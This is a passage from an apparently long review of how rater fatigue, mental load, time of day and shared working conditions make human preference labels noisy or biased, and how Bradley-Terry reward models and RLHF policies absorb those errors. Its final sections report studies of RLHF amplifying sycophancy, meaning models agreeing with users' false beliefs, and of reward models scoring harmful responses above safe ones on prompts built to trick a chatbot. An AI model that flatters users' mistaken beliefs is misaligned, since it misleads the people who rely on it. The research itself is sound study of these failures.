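| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.33 | 1.09 |

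The ninth sample, 304 commuters in another Australian city, showed no sign of fatigue either. Many individual figures are imprecise, and the Danish commuters' scales do not differ significantly from 1. Separate scales improved the fit significantly in six of the nine samples, but the scales fluctuated or rose instead of falling steadily.

Danish non-commuters are the exception in the table. Their scale dropped from 1 to 0.35 between the first choice and the second, then rose and stayed between about 0.55 and 0.85. Hess and colleagues traced the drop to a habit of picking the left-hand option on the first question, not to fatigue. The habit made the first choices easy to predict, which raised their estimated scale, but those choices revealed little about what people wanted from a journey. A high scale therefore shows that choices are predictable, which can also happen when a rater relies on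 a shortcut.

Separate scales made almost no difference to the estimated trade-offs between attributes. But in eight of the nine samples, the model fitted the data better still when the weights on the attributes could also change with position. Most of these changes had no clear direction. In the British survey, people became more sensitive to cost, safety and travel time as they went on, which Hess and colleagues interpret as people discovering their own preferences. If so, early and later answers differ in the preferences they express as well as in noise, and a single set of scores mixes the two.

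Hess and colleagues suggest that the Dutch survey bored people by repeatedly showing the same nine services. A rater who compares several responses to one prompt in pairs faces similar repetition. With nine responses, for example, each appears in eight of the 36 pairs. Surveys that show new options each time may therefore underestimate how much such raters' judgment worsens as they work.

### Learning first, fatigue later?

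People may still get tired even if the scale stays flat, because learning during the first few questions can cancel out fatigue during the last few. Comparing every position with the first also makes later choices look good if people find the first question the hardest.

Hess and colleagues review earlier studies, several of which found that answers became more reliable at first and then less reliable. Caussade and colleagues (2005) found learning over the first nine choices and fatigue after that, and Hu (2006) found the turning point after six. Brazell and Louviere (1996) saw the same pattern over 96 choices. But Adamowicz and colleagues (1998) found neither learning nor fatigue over eight choices, Phillips and colleagues (2002) found noisier answers in the second half of 12, and Bateman and colleagues (2008) found that the last of 16 choices was the most reliable. Savage and Waldman (2008)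 found a decline among people who answered online, but not among those who answered by post. Many of these studies may not have randomised the order of questions, so some of the turning points could reflect the questions themselves.

These results all describe the average person. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) used a model that allowed people to change in different ways. They surveyed 624 people in Ireland, who each made 16 choices. Each time, they could pick one of two schemes to protect rare fish in a lake, both at a personal cost, or choose to do nothing. The model divided the choices into the first eight, the next four and the last four, and estimated how many people kept the same scale and the same preferences throughout.

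About 66% were stable throughout the sequence of choices. Another 12% differed only in the first eight choices, 20% in both the first eight and the last four, and fewer than 2% only in the last four. The researchers chose this division of the sequence because it fitted best, but the stable share was between 60% and 76% with other divisions.

Campbell and colleagues call any change in the last four choices fatigue, although some of these changes do not look like carelessness. By the end, about 12% of people had become much more sensitive to price, and the number of species saved no longer had a clear effect on their choices. They may have started picking the cheaper scheme to finish sooner, which would be a systematic shift rather than random error. Another 10% changed in how random their choices were, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether they became more random or less.

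In a simpler model that assumed everyone changed in the same way, scale fell 12% over the last four choices. So a mild average decline can come from a minority who change a lot. *Learning and fatigue effects revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014) likewise concludes that the size of these effects depends on how a model handles differences between people, which may partly explain why earlier studies disagree.

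The clearest evidence of learning comes from a laboratory experiment. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, had 308 people choose from each of 15 sets of two to four lotteries five times. Participants received no feedback and could put off a decision at a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first round. Over the session, fewer people violated transitivity, and participants did not put off decisions more often. Familiarity with the sets probably helped, whereas most raters see new prompts all the time.

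### Session drift at Bing

Choice experiments are short, so the best data on longer sessions come from the search engine Bing, where raters score how well web pages answer a query. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand of these scores from around the world. Raters chose one of five labels from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

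These raters had better training than most crowd workers. They read tens of pages of guidelines, passed a qualifying test and faced ongoing audits that compared their scores with those of peers and specialists. Bing paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers who have less training and an incentive to work fast.

They defined a session as a run of labels with no break longer than an hour. The queries and pages within a session came in random order, and the statistical model allowed for differences between raters. Three things changed as a session went on:

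- Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour, or 0.013 points per label.
- The difference between one score and the next shrank by 0.016 points per label.
- The time spent on each label fell by 0.16 seconds per label.

The two figures for rising scores imply a pace of roughly 84 labels an hour, or one every 43 seconds. At that pace, the third figure means each label takes about 13 seconds less after an hour. Raters could not keep speeding up at that rate for a whole day, so the straight line probably describes the start of a session better than the end.

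A drift of about one point in an hour is small compared with the 25 points between neighbouring labels. But Thomas and colleagues usually see differences of at most a few points between an existing version of the search engine and an improved one. If raters scored one version's results at the start of their sessions and the other's four hours later, a steady drift would raise the second version's score by more than four points.

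### Time of day and day of the week

Scores depend more on when a rater works than on an hour of drift. Scores at 2 p.m. local time were almost two points above average, while scores between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. were much lower. The pattern remained after allowing for who was working at each hour. Scores also varied by up to about two points with the day of the week, and this pattern differed between countries. Raters in the United States were more generous at weekends, and those in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays.

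In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures dropped by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight, compared with a normal daily variation of about 0.1. Most of the change came from raters in a few countries, and the score returned to normal when Bing collected new labels. The drop coincided with the start of a major religious festival observed in most of those countries. Thomas and colleagues think changes in sleep and meals could be the reason, but they did not interview the raters.

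These changes are systematic, but they may not affect pairwise choices if a rater who becomes more generous raises both scores equally. The risk is greater when developers turn separate ratings into preferences, or when raters score the outputs of two models at different times.

### Fatigue or growing skill?

Thomas and colleagues attribute the drift within sessions mainly to mental fatigue. Raters have to check several qualities of a page, including its expertise and whether it suits the user's location. A tired rater may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check. This would explain why scores rise and vary less, and why raters take less time. Another possibility they mention is that the form made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

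Faster work alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants also sped up considerably, but their choices became more consistent. The shrinking gap between successive scores could also have a cause other than fatigue, since a rater who has seen more examples may use extreme labels less often.

Two facts favour fatigue over skill as the explanation for the drift. The raters had already trained and qualified, so they had less left to learn than people answering an unfamiliar survey. The researchers also measured the drift from the start of each session, and improvement in skill should carry over between sessions rather than start again after every long break. Raters might need to warm up again each session, but that effect should level off after a few pages.

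Raters working between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. gave the harshest scores, which is hard to explain if tiredness makes raters more generous. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood, which also varies over the day, could explain the daily pattern. Boredom with a repetitive task may also affect scores differently from lack of sleep. Some of the drift within sessions could be a time-of-day effect, because sessions that begin in the morning run into the hours when scores are highest.

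The Bing data show how labels changed but not whether they became less accurate, so they cannot settle the matter. To find out, researchers would need to place pages with known answers, or repeats of the same page, at random points in each session. If late labels matched the known answers less often than early ones, or late repeats matched each other less often than early repeats, skill could not explain the drift. For now, reduced effort is the more likely cause, but how much it harms the labels is unknown. Thomas and colleagues cite two other studies of crowd workers that found growing boredom and fatigue but mixed effects on the quality of their work.

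### Drift in other labelling work

Labels also drift in other tasks, though not always towards general leniency or harshness. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises an experiment in which people decided whether statements were hateful or offensive. The more statements they had already labelled, the less likely they were to apply either label, an effect that was small but statistically significant. Fatigue could cause this if "no" is the easier answer, but people may also get used to offensive language, or distress may change how they respond to it.

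A rater's answer can also depend on the previous item. Unlike fatigue, this effect can occur at any point in a session. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear evidence of it in three crowdsourced datasets. A poor item sometimes lowered the next item's score and sometimes raised it.

Earlier studies of search ratings also found effects in opposite directions. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Scholer and colleagues in which raters first saw 20 documents of controlled quality. Raters who started with good documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower, on a four-point scale, than raters who started with poor ones. Bing's own data showed the opposite pattern. When the first label in a session was "perfect", later labels of "perfect" were 47% more common than usual. Generous raters could explain some of this, since they are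 more likely both to start with a high label and to continue with high ones.

These effects violate the assumption that errors on different comparisons are independent. Randomising the order of comparisons stops the effects from always favouring the same items, but each rater's errors remain correlated, so 100 labels from one session carry less information than 100 independent ones.

### From 16 questions to a working day

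No published study appears to measure how preference labels for language-model responses change within a working session. The nearest evidence comes from short series of choices about trains, tolls and fish or from long sessions of rating web pages one at a time.

At the pace of Bing's raters, 16 labels take about 11 minutes, and an eight-hour day without breaks would produce about 670. Even the experiment with 96 choices would last little more than an hour. Most choice experiments therefore cover only the period in which people are still getting used to the task, when learning is most likely to hide fatigue. Their failure to find a decline is good evidence that raters can answer 10 or 15 comparisons without getting worse, at least when the options keep changing, but it is little evidence of how well raters judge in their fifth hour.

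The number of comparisons also predicts rater fatigue poorly, because comparisons vary so much in length. Contractors comparing short video clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer, so 16 answers took about a minute. The experts in *GDPval* needed over an hour for an average comparison, so 16 would take them at least two working days. Thomas and colleagues measured drift both by hours and by number of labels, but the two rise together in steady work, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

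Fatigue in pairwise labels could also take a form that neither kind of study would detect well. Bing's raters could save effort by calling a page good, but raters who are asked which response is better don't have that option. They might instead answer at random, which would lower β_t, or use a shortcut such as picking the longer response, which could keep their labels predictable but make them less informative about quality. Developers could look for both changes by recording the time and position of each label, provided that they assign the pairs in random order. Those records would make it easier to set limits on session length than Bradley and Daly's rule of ten comparisons, which rests on a single survey about trains.

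## Does a heavier mental load make choices less consistent?

Fatigue builds up over a session, but cognitive load can overtax even a rater who has just started. The load can come from a second task done while choosing, such as keeping a number in mind, or from the comparison itself, when the options are long, technical or different in many ways.

Most experiments use a memory task, such as memorising numbers, because it lets researchers change the load without changing the options. If they assign the load at random, they can attribute any reliable difference in people's choices to it. Load from the comparison itself is harder to isolate. If raters are less consistent about long answers, the cause may be the effort of following them, or the answers may be closer in quality. The memory experiments avoid this problem, but they are only an indirect guide to preference labels because raters don't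 normally memorise numbers while they work.

### Dividing money while remembering a number

In *Economic Rationality under Cognitive Load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) report two laboratory experiments that used a memory task and found no loss of consistency. Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes one of them in detail. In each round, 178 students in Athens saw a number for four seconds, made a decision, and then had ten seconds to type the number from memory. The number had eight digits for 87 students and one digit for the other 91. Students could earn more by remembering the number than from the decision, so they had a reason to put the memory task first.

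In each of the main task's 60 rounds, students divided points between two accounts. The computer would pay out only one account, and each was equally likely to be chosen. Each round had a different exchange rate, which set how many points a student gave up in one account to gain a point in the other.

The researchers tested whether the choices satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Under GARP, a student who chooses split X when split Y is also available should not later choose Y when X is available with points to spare. The rule also covers chains of choices, so it excludes cycles. If a student's choices satisfy GARP, a single score for each split could explain all the choices, which is close to what a reward model assumes.

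A single contradiction violates GARP, so researchers measure how far a person's choices are from satisfying it. The cost-efficiency index is the fraction to which every budget would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and simulated students who chose at random averaged 0.78. Another measure is the size of the largest set of choices that do not contradict each other. The students also did arithmetic while remembering a number, to check that the memory task was demanding enough.

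| Result | One-digit number | Eight-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct multiplications | 55.8% | 39.1% |
| Correct additions | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Average cost-efficiency index | 0.927 | 0.939 |
| Average largest consistent set, out of 60 choices | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Choices that favoured the more expensive account | 33.3% | 34.2% |

The longer number clearly hurt arithmetic, but the small differences in the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

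This is good evidence against a large effect. Given how much scores varied, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 0.037 in the index, which is a quarter of the gap between these students' scores and those of random choosers. It could have missed a smaller rise in noise. For the size of the largest consistent set, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was between two and three choices. Drichoutis and Nayga state that they could detect a difference of one choice, but they based this on an earlier study with 25 choices per person, and scores in their own experiment varied nearly three times as much.

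The design may also have reduced the effect of the load. Students had no time limit for dividing the points, and those with the longer number took more time on average. Students also recalled eight digits about as often after dividing points (37%) as after clicking a button (34%). Dividing points therefore seems to use little working memory, so a memory task would probably not disrupt it much.

### Do stress and sleepiness reduce consistency?

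Stress differs from cognitive load, but it can also push people from careful reasoning towards intuition. In *Cortisol meets GARP*, Cettolin, Dalton and colleagues (2019) asked 100 people to hold a hand in water for up to 90 seconds. The water was ice-cold for 56 people and pleasantly warm for 44. Twenty minutes later, when the stress hormone cortisol normally peaks, everyone made 50 choices like those in the Athens experiment. The cold water raised cortisol but did not affect consistency on any of four measures. In a second experiment, people who started choosing straight after the cold water were, if anything, more consistent than those given warm water.

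Drichoutis and Nayga describe a similar result for sleepiness. Castillo and colleagues had morning and evening types make such choices at a time of day that either suited them or didn't. Those tested at the wrong time of day reported being sleepier and took more risks, but their choices were just as consistent.

All of these null results rely on the same kind of index, and these indices are not very reliable. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested the two most common ones with data from over 1,600 people. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. In one experiment, 148 people completed sets of 40 choices twice, and the reliability of the cost-efficiency index was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen displayed the choices. By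 the standard they used, anything below 0.5 is poor.

This weakens the null results only slightly. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to similarity between people, not to large measurement errors. They are most concerned about research on which traits are associated with consistency, because it requires telling individuals apart. Experiments on load and stress compare the averages of randomly assigned groups, which is possible even if individual scores are unreliable. If half the variation in the Athens scores were measurement error, removing it all would have lowered the smallest detectable drop from about 0.037 to 0.026.

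### Picking the longest line

Measuring how good a person's choices are, and not just how consistent, requires a task with a right answer. In *Visual judgments of length in the economics laboratory*, Duffy, Gussman and Smith (2021) asked 92 people to pick the longest of two to six lines and paid them more for longer lines. Each person made 100 choices, half while remembering a six-digit number and half while remembering a single digit, in random order. They could see only one line at a time and clicked letters to switch between them. Every round lasted 15 seconds, so nobody could finish sooner by rushing.

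When people had six digits to remember, they picked the longest line about 3 percentage points less often and stopped looking about 0.4 seconds earlier. They had viewed the longest line in 99% of all rounds, so most mistakes must have come from misjudging lengths rather than overlooking the longest one.

The difficulty of the comparison affected accuracy much more than the memory task did. In the easy rounds, the longest line was at least 40 pixels longer than any other, and in the hard rounds another line was only one pixel shorter. Compared with medium rounds, people picked the longest line 35 to 40 percentage points more often in easy rounds and about 30 points less often in hard ones. Each additional line lowered the success rate by about 5 points. Part of that drop is unrelated to load, because a random guess is right half the time with two lines but only a sixth of the time with six.

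In the Bradley-Terry model, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 72% corresponds to a 14% drop in the scale, β, compared with a 43% drop by the tenth choice in the Dutch railway survey. The load did not seem to change the shape of the error distribution. Duffy and colleagues found that a Gumbel distribution, which leads to the Bradley-Terry formula, fitted the errors better than a normal distribution under both loads. For this simple task, the formula still seems to work under load, with a somewhat lower scale.

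The line task may have been more sensitive to load than the Athens task because people had limited time and had to remember one line while looking at the next. Each person also chose under both loads, which made small effects easier to detect. A rater who scrolls between two long answers relies on memory in a similar way, although judging an answer involves much more than judging a length.

### Simple bets with known and unknown odds

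Load can also affect some choices but not others, as Dominiak and Duersch found in *Choice under uncertainty and cognitive load* (2024). They compared people who had nothing to remember with people who had a light or a heavy memory task. Everyone made six choices, each between two options. Load made no difference when people chose between a larger and a smaller guaranteed sum of money. It also didn't change their attitude to bets with unknown odds.

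Mental load affected choices when the odds were known. People doing a memory task were more likely to choose a lottery that was worse than the alternative for anyone, whatever their attitude to risk. They were also less likely to treat a two-stage lottery like a one-stage lottery with the same overall odds. Both effects were strongest among people who did well on reasoning tests.

Dominiak and Duersch explain this by assuming that careful reasoning needs working memory and intuition does not. Under load, people rely more on intuition, which affects only choices that require reasoning and affects the best reasoners most. If this is right, load would lower the scale more for some comparisons than for others. Raters would still judge obvious pairs well but would become less reliable on pairs that need thought, and expert raters might be affected the most. People made each choice only once, though,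 so those who picked the worse lottery may have slipped or misunderstood the odds.

The experiment also suggests that even a light memory task may affect choices. People in the low-load condition of the Athens and line experiments still had to remember one digit, so those experiments may understate the full effect of load.

Random error can easily look like a change in preference. Suppose someone takes a gamble over a sure payment 80% of the time. If load halves the scale, the rate drops to 67%, and the person seems more cautious. Someone who normally gambles 20% of the time would gamble 33% of the time and seem bolder. This could help explain why studies of load and risk disagree. Dominiak and Duersch list four studies that found more caution under load, one that found less and two that found no change. In one of the two that found no change, Olschewski and colleagues gave some people a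 demanding listening task and concluded that it made their choices more random without shifting their preferences.

### Consistent but wrong

A heavier mental load can even make people's choices more consistent. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) describes five experiments on choices between pairs of products, which found that people who relied more on their emotional reactions had more consistent preferences. Duffy and colleagues report that in one of these experiments, people under a high memory load made fewer intransitive choices than people under a low load.

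One possible reason is that people under load use simpler rules. Suppose a rater with enough time and attention picks the better answer 80% of the time and makes random errors on the rest, which gives a test-retest consistency of 68%. Under load, the same rater always picks the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs. Consistency rises to 100% and cycles disappear, but accuracy falls by 20 points. A developer who checked only for contradictions would conclude that the labels had improved.

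The Athens task allows the same kind of mistake. A student who always puts every point in the same account satisfies GARP perfectly, but often buys the more expensive points when cheaper ones have the same chance of paying out. Drichoutis and Nayga found that students favoured the more expensive account about a third of the time under either load. A switch to this kind of consistent but worse rule under the heavier load therefore cannot explain their null result.

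Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues show in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that when noise in the brain disrupts a decision, a way of choosing that produces some intransitive choices can be more accurate overall. Removing labels because they form cycles could therefore discard useful judgements.

### A rule that was too hard to carry over

Researchers controlled the load directly in the memory experiments but only inferred it in the closest studies of comparisons for reward learning. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a rule for comparing short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost points for each move and could collect coins worth a point each.

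Three groups of ten people took part, and each person compared 50 pairs of clips. One group learned to prefer the clip with the higher score so far, which only requires adding up the points. The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people follow this rule. Another group learned to prefer the clip that could lead to the higher final score, which also requires working out the best route from where each clip ends. A control group learned no rule.

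When people judged clips from the world in which they had trained, both groups followed their rule more closely than the control group did. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new participants, who learned a rule with the vehicle but judged clips of a spaceship in a world with different rewards. The easy rule still changed people's choices, but the hard one had no significant effect.

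Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a hard rule and then a second world overloaded people. In a survey with seven-point scales, the hard-rule group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the easy-rule group. The hard-rule group rated their ability to work out the required score at 4.6, compared with 6.0. They also agreed with their rule more often, so reluctance to follow it is an unlikely explanation. In the earlier experiment, which had only one world to learn, the two groups did not differ significantly on focus or ability.

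This is suggestive, but a focus rating of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", and each group was small. The researchers also replaced people who failed a comprehension test, which may have removed those who struggled most. Another explanation is that the control group's choices already fitted the hard rule fairly well without training, so training had less room to improve them. Separating the two explanations would require teaching everyone the same rule and varying only how much else they had to keep in mind.

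Despite the failure to carry over, reward functions learned from the hard-rule group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's labels, even in the new world.

### How raters read long answers

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read while comparing chatbot answers. They showed each of 1,000 pairs to three raters, blurring the text except where the rater moved the mouse. A prompt and its two answers together averaged 356 words. Their dataset, PreferRead, gives the most direct view of the effort that goes into a preference label, but they did not vary the mental load.

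Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, which happened in about 18% of comparisons. This could mean demanding comparisons produce noisier labels. But raters would also hesitate if the answers were equally good, and two raters with different tastes could disagree even on an easy comparison. Similarly, people in the line experiment took longer on rounds they got wrong, probably in part because those rounds were harder.

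Raters who agreed were more likely to have reread something, so rereading does not always indicate difficulty. They most often returned to the answer they then chose, which suggests a final check. Blurring the text may itself have added some load, and several people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

Raters often skipped the later parts of answers, especially the answer they rejected. This saves effort and may do no harm if the beginning already shows which answer is better. De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed had read about as much of the text as raters who agreed. But if an answer starts well and makes a serious mistake in its last paragraph, all three raters may stop early and prefer it, and their agreement would not reveal the mistake.

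## What does a reward model learn from noisy or cyclic labels?

Fatigue, mental load and cyclic preferences can affect a trained system only through the scores that its reward model learns. In the four examples below, we calculate those scores for two or three answers to one prompt, called A, B and C. We assume that labels are plentiful and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

Real datasets are much sparser. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that raters typically compare each response only once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. The reward model then has to rely on comparisons of similar responses to other prompts. Here, A, B and C stand for kinds of answer, such as long technical ones, instead of single answers.

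In each example, the reward model ranks answers by total wins, as it does whenever raters compare every pair equally often. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival than one with a lower score, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* and point out that ranking by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. They use the result to study hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they applied or how tired they were.

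### Even random flips

Suppose people choose A over B with probability p, and a share ε of all labels then flips at random. The labels favour A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If 10% of labels flip, a 90% preference becomes 82%, and the score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5. Larger gaps shrink more:

| People who choose A | Labels that favour A | Gap without flips | Gap with flips |
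|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 100% | 90% | No limit | 2.20 |

The answers stay in the same order as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The formula changes every answer's average win rate in the same way, so the answer with the highest win rate still has the highest after the change.

The main drawback is that developers need more labels. Flipping 10% of labels reduces A's lead over 50% by a fifth. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so developers need about 1.6 times as many labels for the same certainty. With 30% flips, they need about six times as many.

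A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the formula and recover the 90% from the 82%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds such a correction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The theory assumes a known flip rate, but in practice developers have to tune it. If they set it too high, they overcorrect. For example, if the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 15%, the 82% becomes 96% and the gap rises to 3.1.

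Some biases turn into even noise if the software shuffles the answers. Suppose a rater who leans towards the left-hand answer never errs when the better answer is on the left, but errs 20% of the time when it is on the right. With random positions, the error rate is 10% for every pair. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to treat one-sided errors as even ones. One of its examples is a rater who always favours one model's outputs, whatever their quality. Shuffling can't remove that bias, because it depends on the text and not the position.

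### Errors that depend on the answer

Now suppose some answers are harder to judge than others. People choose A over B 55% of the time and B over C 99% of the time. A is the best of the three, but it is long and hard to read, so people choose it over C only 60% of the time. If errors depended only on the gap in quality, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, people would choose A over C 99.2% of the time.

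With 100 labels for each pair, B has 45 + 99 = 144 wins, A has 55 + 60 = 115 and C has 41. The reward model therefore ranks B first. If C's score is 0, A's is 1.15 and B's is 1.59.

| Comparison | People's choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| B over C | 99% | 83% |
| A over C | 60% | 76% |

When the penalty weight τ in policy training is 0.5, the gap of 0.44 in B's favour multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 2.4, even though most people prefer A.

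A beats each of the other answers by majority vote, so it is a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to choose such an option and that RLHF inherits this weakness. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise prove that the learned order can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair.

The ranking also depends on which pairs raters see, so adding a poor answer like C can reverse the order of two good ones. If raters compared only A and B, A would come first. With C included, B comes first unless raters compare A with B about four times as often as they compare either one with C.

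We also can't tell from the labels how much better A is, because choices reveal only the reward gap divided by the noise, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. All three percentages would fit if A led B by about as much as B led C, and the scale β were 1 for B against C but about 0.045 for the two pairs that include A.

If a whole prompt is difficult, all of its pairs share a lower scale β, so the reward model keeps the order of the answers but shrinks the gaps between them. For a gap of 2.2 and τ at 0.5, halving β means that training multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 9 instead of 81. The policy therefore learns less from the prompts that raters find hardest.

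Fatigue also preserves the ranking of answers if it only makes choices more random and raters see the pairs in random order. Each pair then gets the same mixture of labels from fresh and tired raters, so the average error still depends only on the gap in quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result, that the ranking is preserved when the noise has the same distribution for every answer. Cognitive load from long or technical answers breaks this condition because it affects some answers more than others. Fatigue can break it too, for example if long answers tend to come up late in a session.

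Pooling criteria can also distort a reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparison data, in which half the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is more harmless. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness. This fits the Borda account but is weak evidence for it specifically, because any single score has to compromise between two criteria.

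### A systematic shift

Even a small shift in raters' preferences can reach the policy if it is in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow such a shift through each stage of training. They suppose that stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. For example, raters under strain might favour answers that offer immediate emotional support over those that move on to practical advice.

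Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the supportive answer. The overall share of labels for that answer then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. If people would otherwise be evenly split, it goes from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a gap of

log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12

Policy training multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by exp(0.12/τ). If the policy starts by giving the two answers equally often, after training it gives the supportive one 56% of the time with τ at 0.5 and 77% with τ at 0.1. The weaker penalty (τ = 0.1) turns a 3-point shift in the labels into a 27-point shift in behaviour.

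The same shift has a larger effect on a lopsided pair. Going from 95% to 98% adds 0.95 to the gap, about eight times as much as going from 50% to 53%. However, mood may cause a smaller shift when a pair is already lopsided.

Adding raters would not reduce the 3-point shift. With 100 independent labels, the standard error of the share is 5 points, so the shift is hard to see. With 10,000, the standard error is half a point, and the estimate is close to 53% instead of the correct 50%.

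Shared conditions make the shift harder to detect. Raters who work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material may err together. If each rater gives one label and raters work in equal groups of n, the number of independent labels they are worth is

N_eff = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of raters and ρ is the correlation between labels within a group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with ρ at 0.1, which gives an effective sample of about 48. The standard error is then 7 points, not the 1.6 points that an analyst would calculate for 1,000 independent labels. Hiring ten times as many people into the same five groups would only raise the effective sample to about 50. To gain much precision, a developer would need more groups, and to remove the shift, some of those groups would have to work under different conditions.

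This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among RLHF raters. Their percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation within groups of these raters. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether labels drift with time on task or recent exposure to distressing prompts, after allowing for changes in topic and instructions. Finding no drift would weaken the hypothesis.

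The arithmetic applies to any shared bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study one such bias, sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In their analysis, when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. The average reward can therefore favour correction even when people usually prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log odds are slightly negative.

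Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of training's effect on behaviour depends on the starting policy. If training multiplied the odds of agreement by 3.3, a policy that initially agreed 50% of the time would then agree 77% of the time, while one that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach about 3%.

To see how common such gaps are, they had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt in a set where the user had made a mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This is good evidence that reward models favor agreement on some prompts, but the experiment did not trace this back to raters. We would also largely expect the direction of these changes from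 the scores.

### A cycle of strong preferences

In the last example, people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time. With 100 labels for each pair, every answer has 90 + 10 = 100 wins, so the reward model gives all three the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, which is no better than guessing.

The reward model would learn the same scores if people were indifferent between the three answers. In either case, policy training would leave the answers' relative probabilities unchanged. This may be reasonable for a perfectly even cycle, since no answer has a better claim to be first. But a developer looking at the scores can't tell strong conflicting preferences from no preference.

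Missing comparisons cause a more serious problem. Suppose raters never compare A with C. The reward model fits the other two pairs perfectly by scoring A 2.2 above B and B 2.2 above C. It therefore scores A 4.4 above C and predicts that people would choose A over C 99% of the time, when they would actually choose C 90% of the time. With τ at 0.5, training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to C's by more than 6,500.

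The mistake would not be visible in the labels, because the two pairs that raters did compare are consistent with a ranking. Which answer comes first depends only on which pair is missing. Without the A–B comparison, B would win, and without the B–C comparison, C would. Adding a few labels for the missing pair doesn't solve the problem. If raters compare A with C a tenth as often as they compare the other pairs, the model still predicts that 95% would choose A over C.

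Training without a separate reward model does not avoid this problem. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO still converts comparisons into a score for each response, and so discards information about how particular pairs relate. To represent a cycle, a model must score pairs of responses instead of single responses.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that any reward model that ranks responses correctly is good enough for finding the best one, even if it gets the sizes of the gaps between their scores wrong. This is clearly true of best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Changing the gaps without changing the order doesn't affect which response scores highest.

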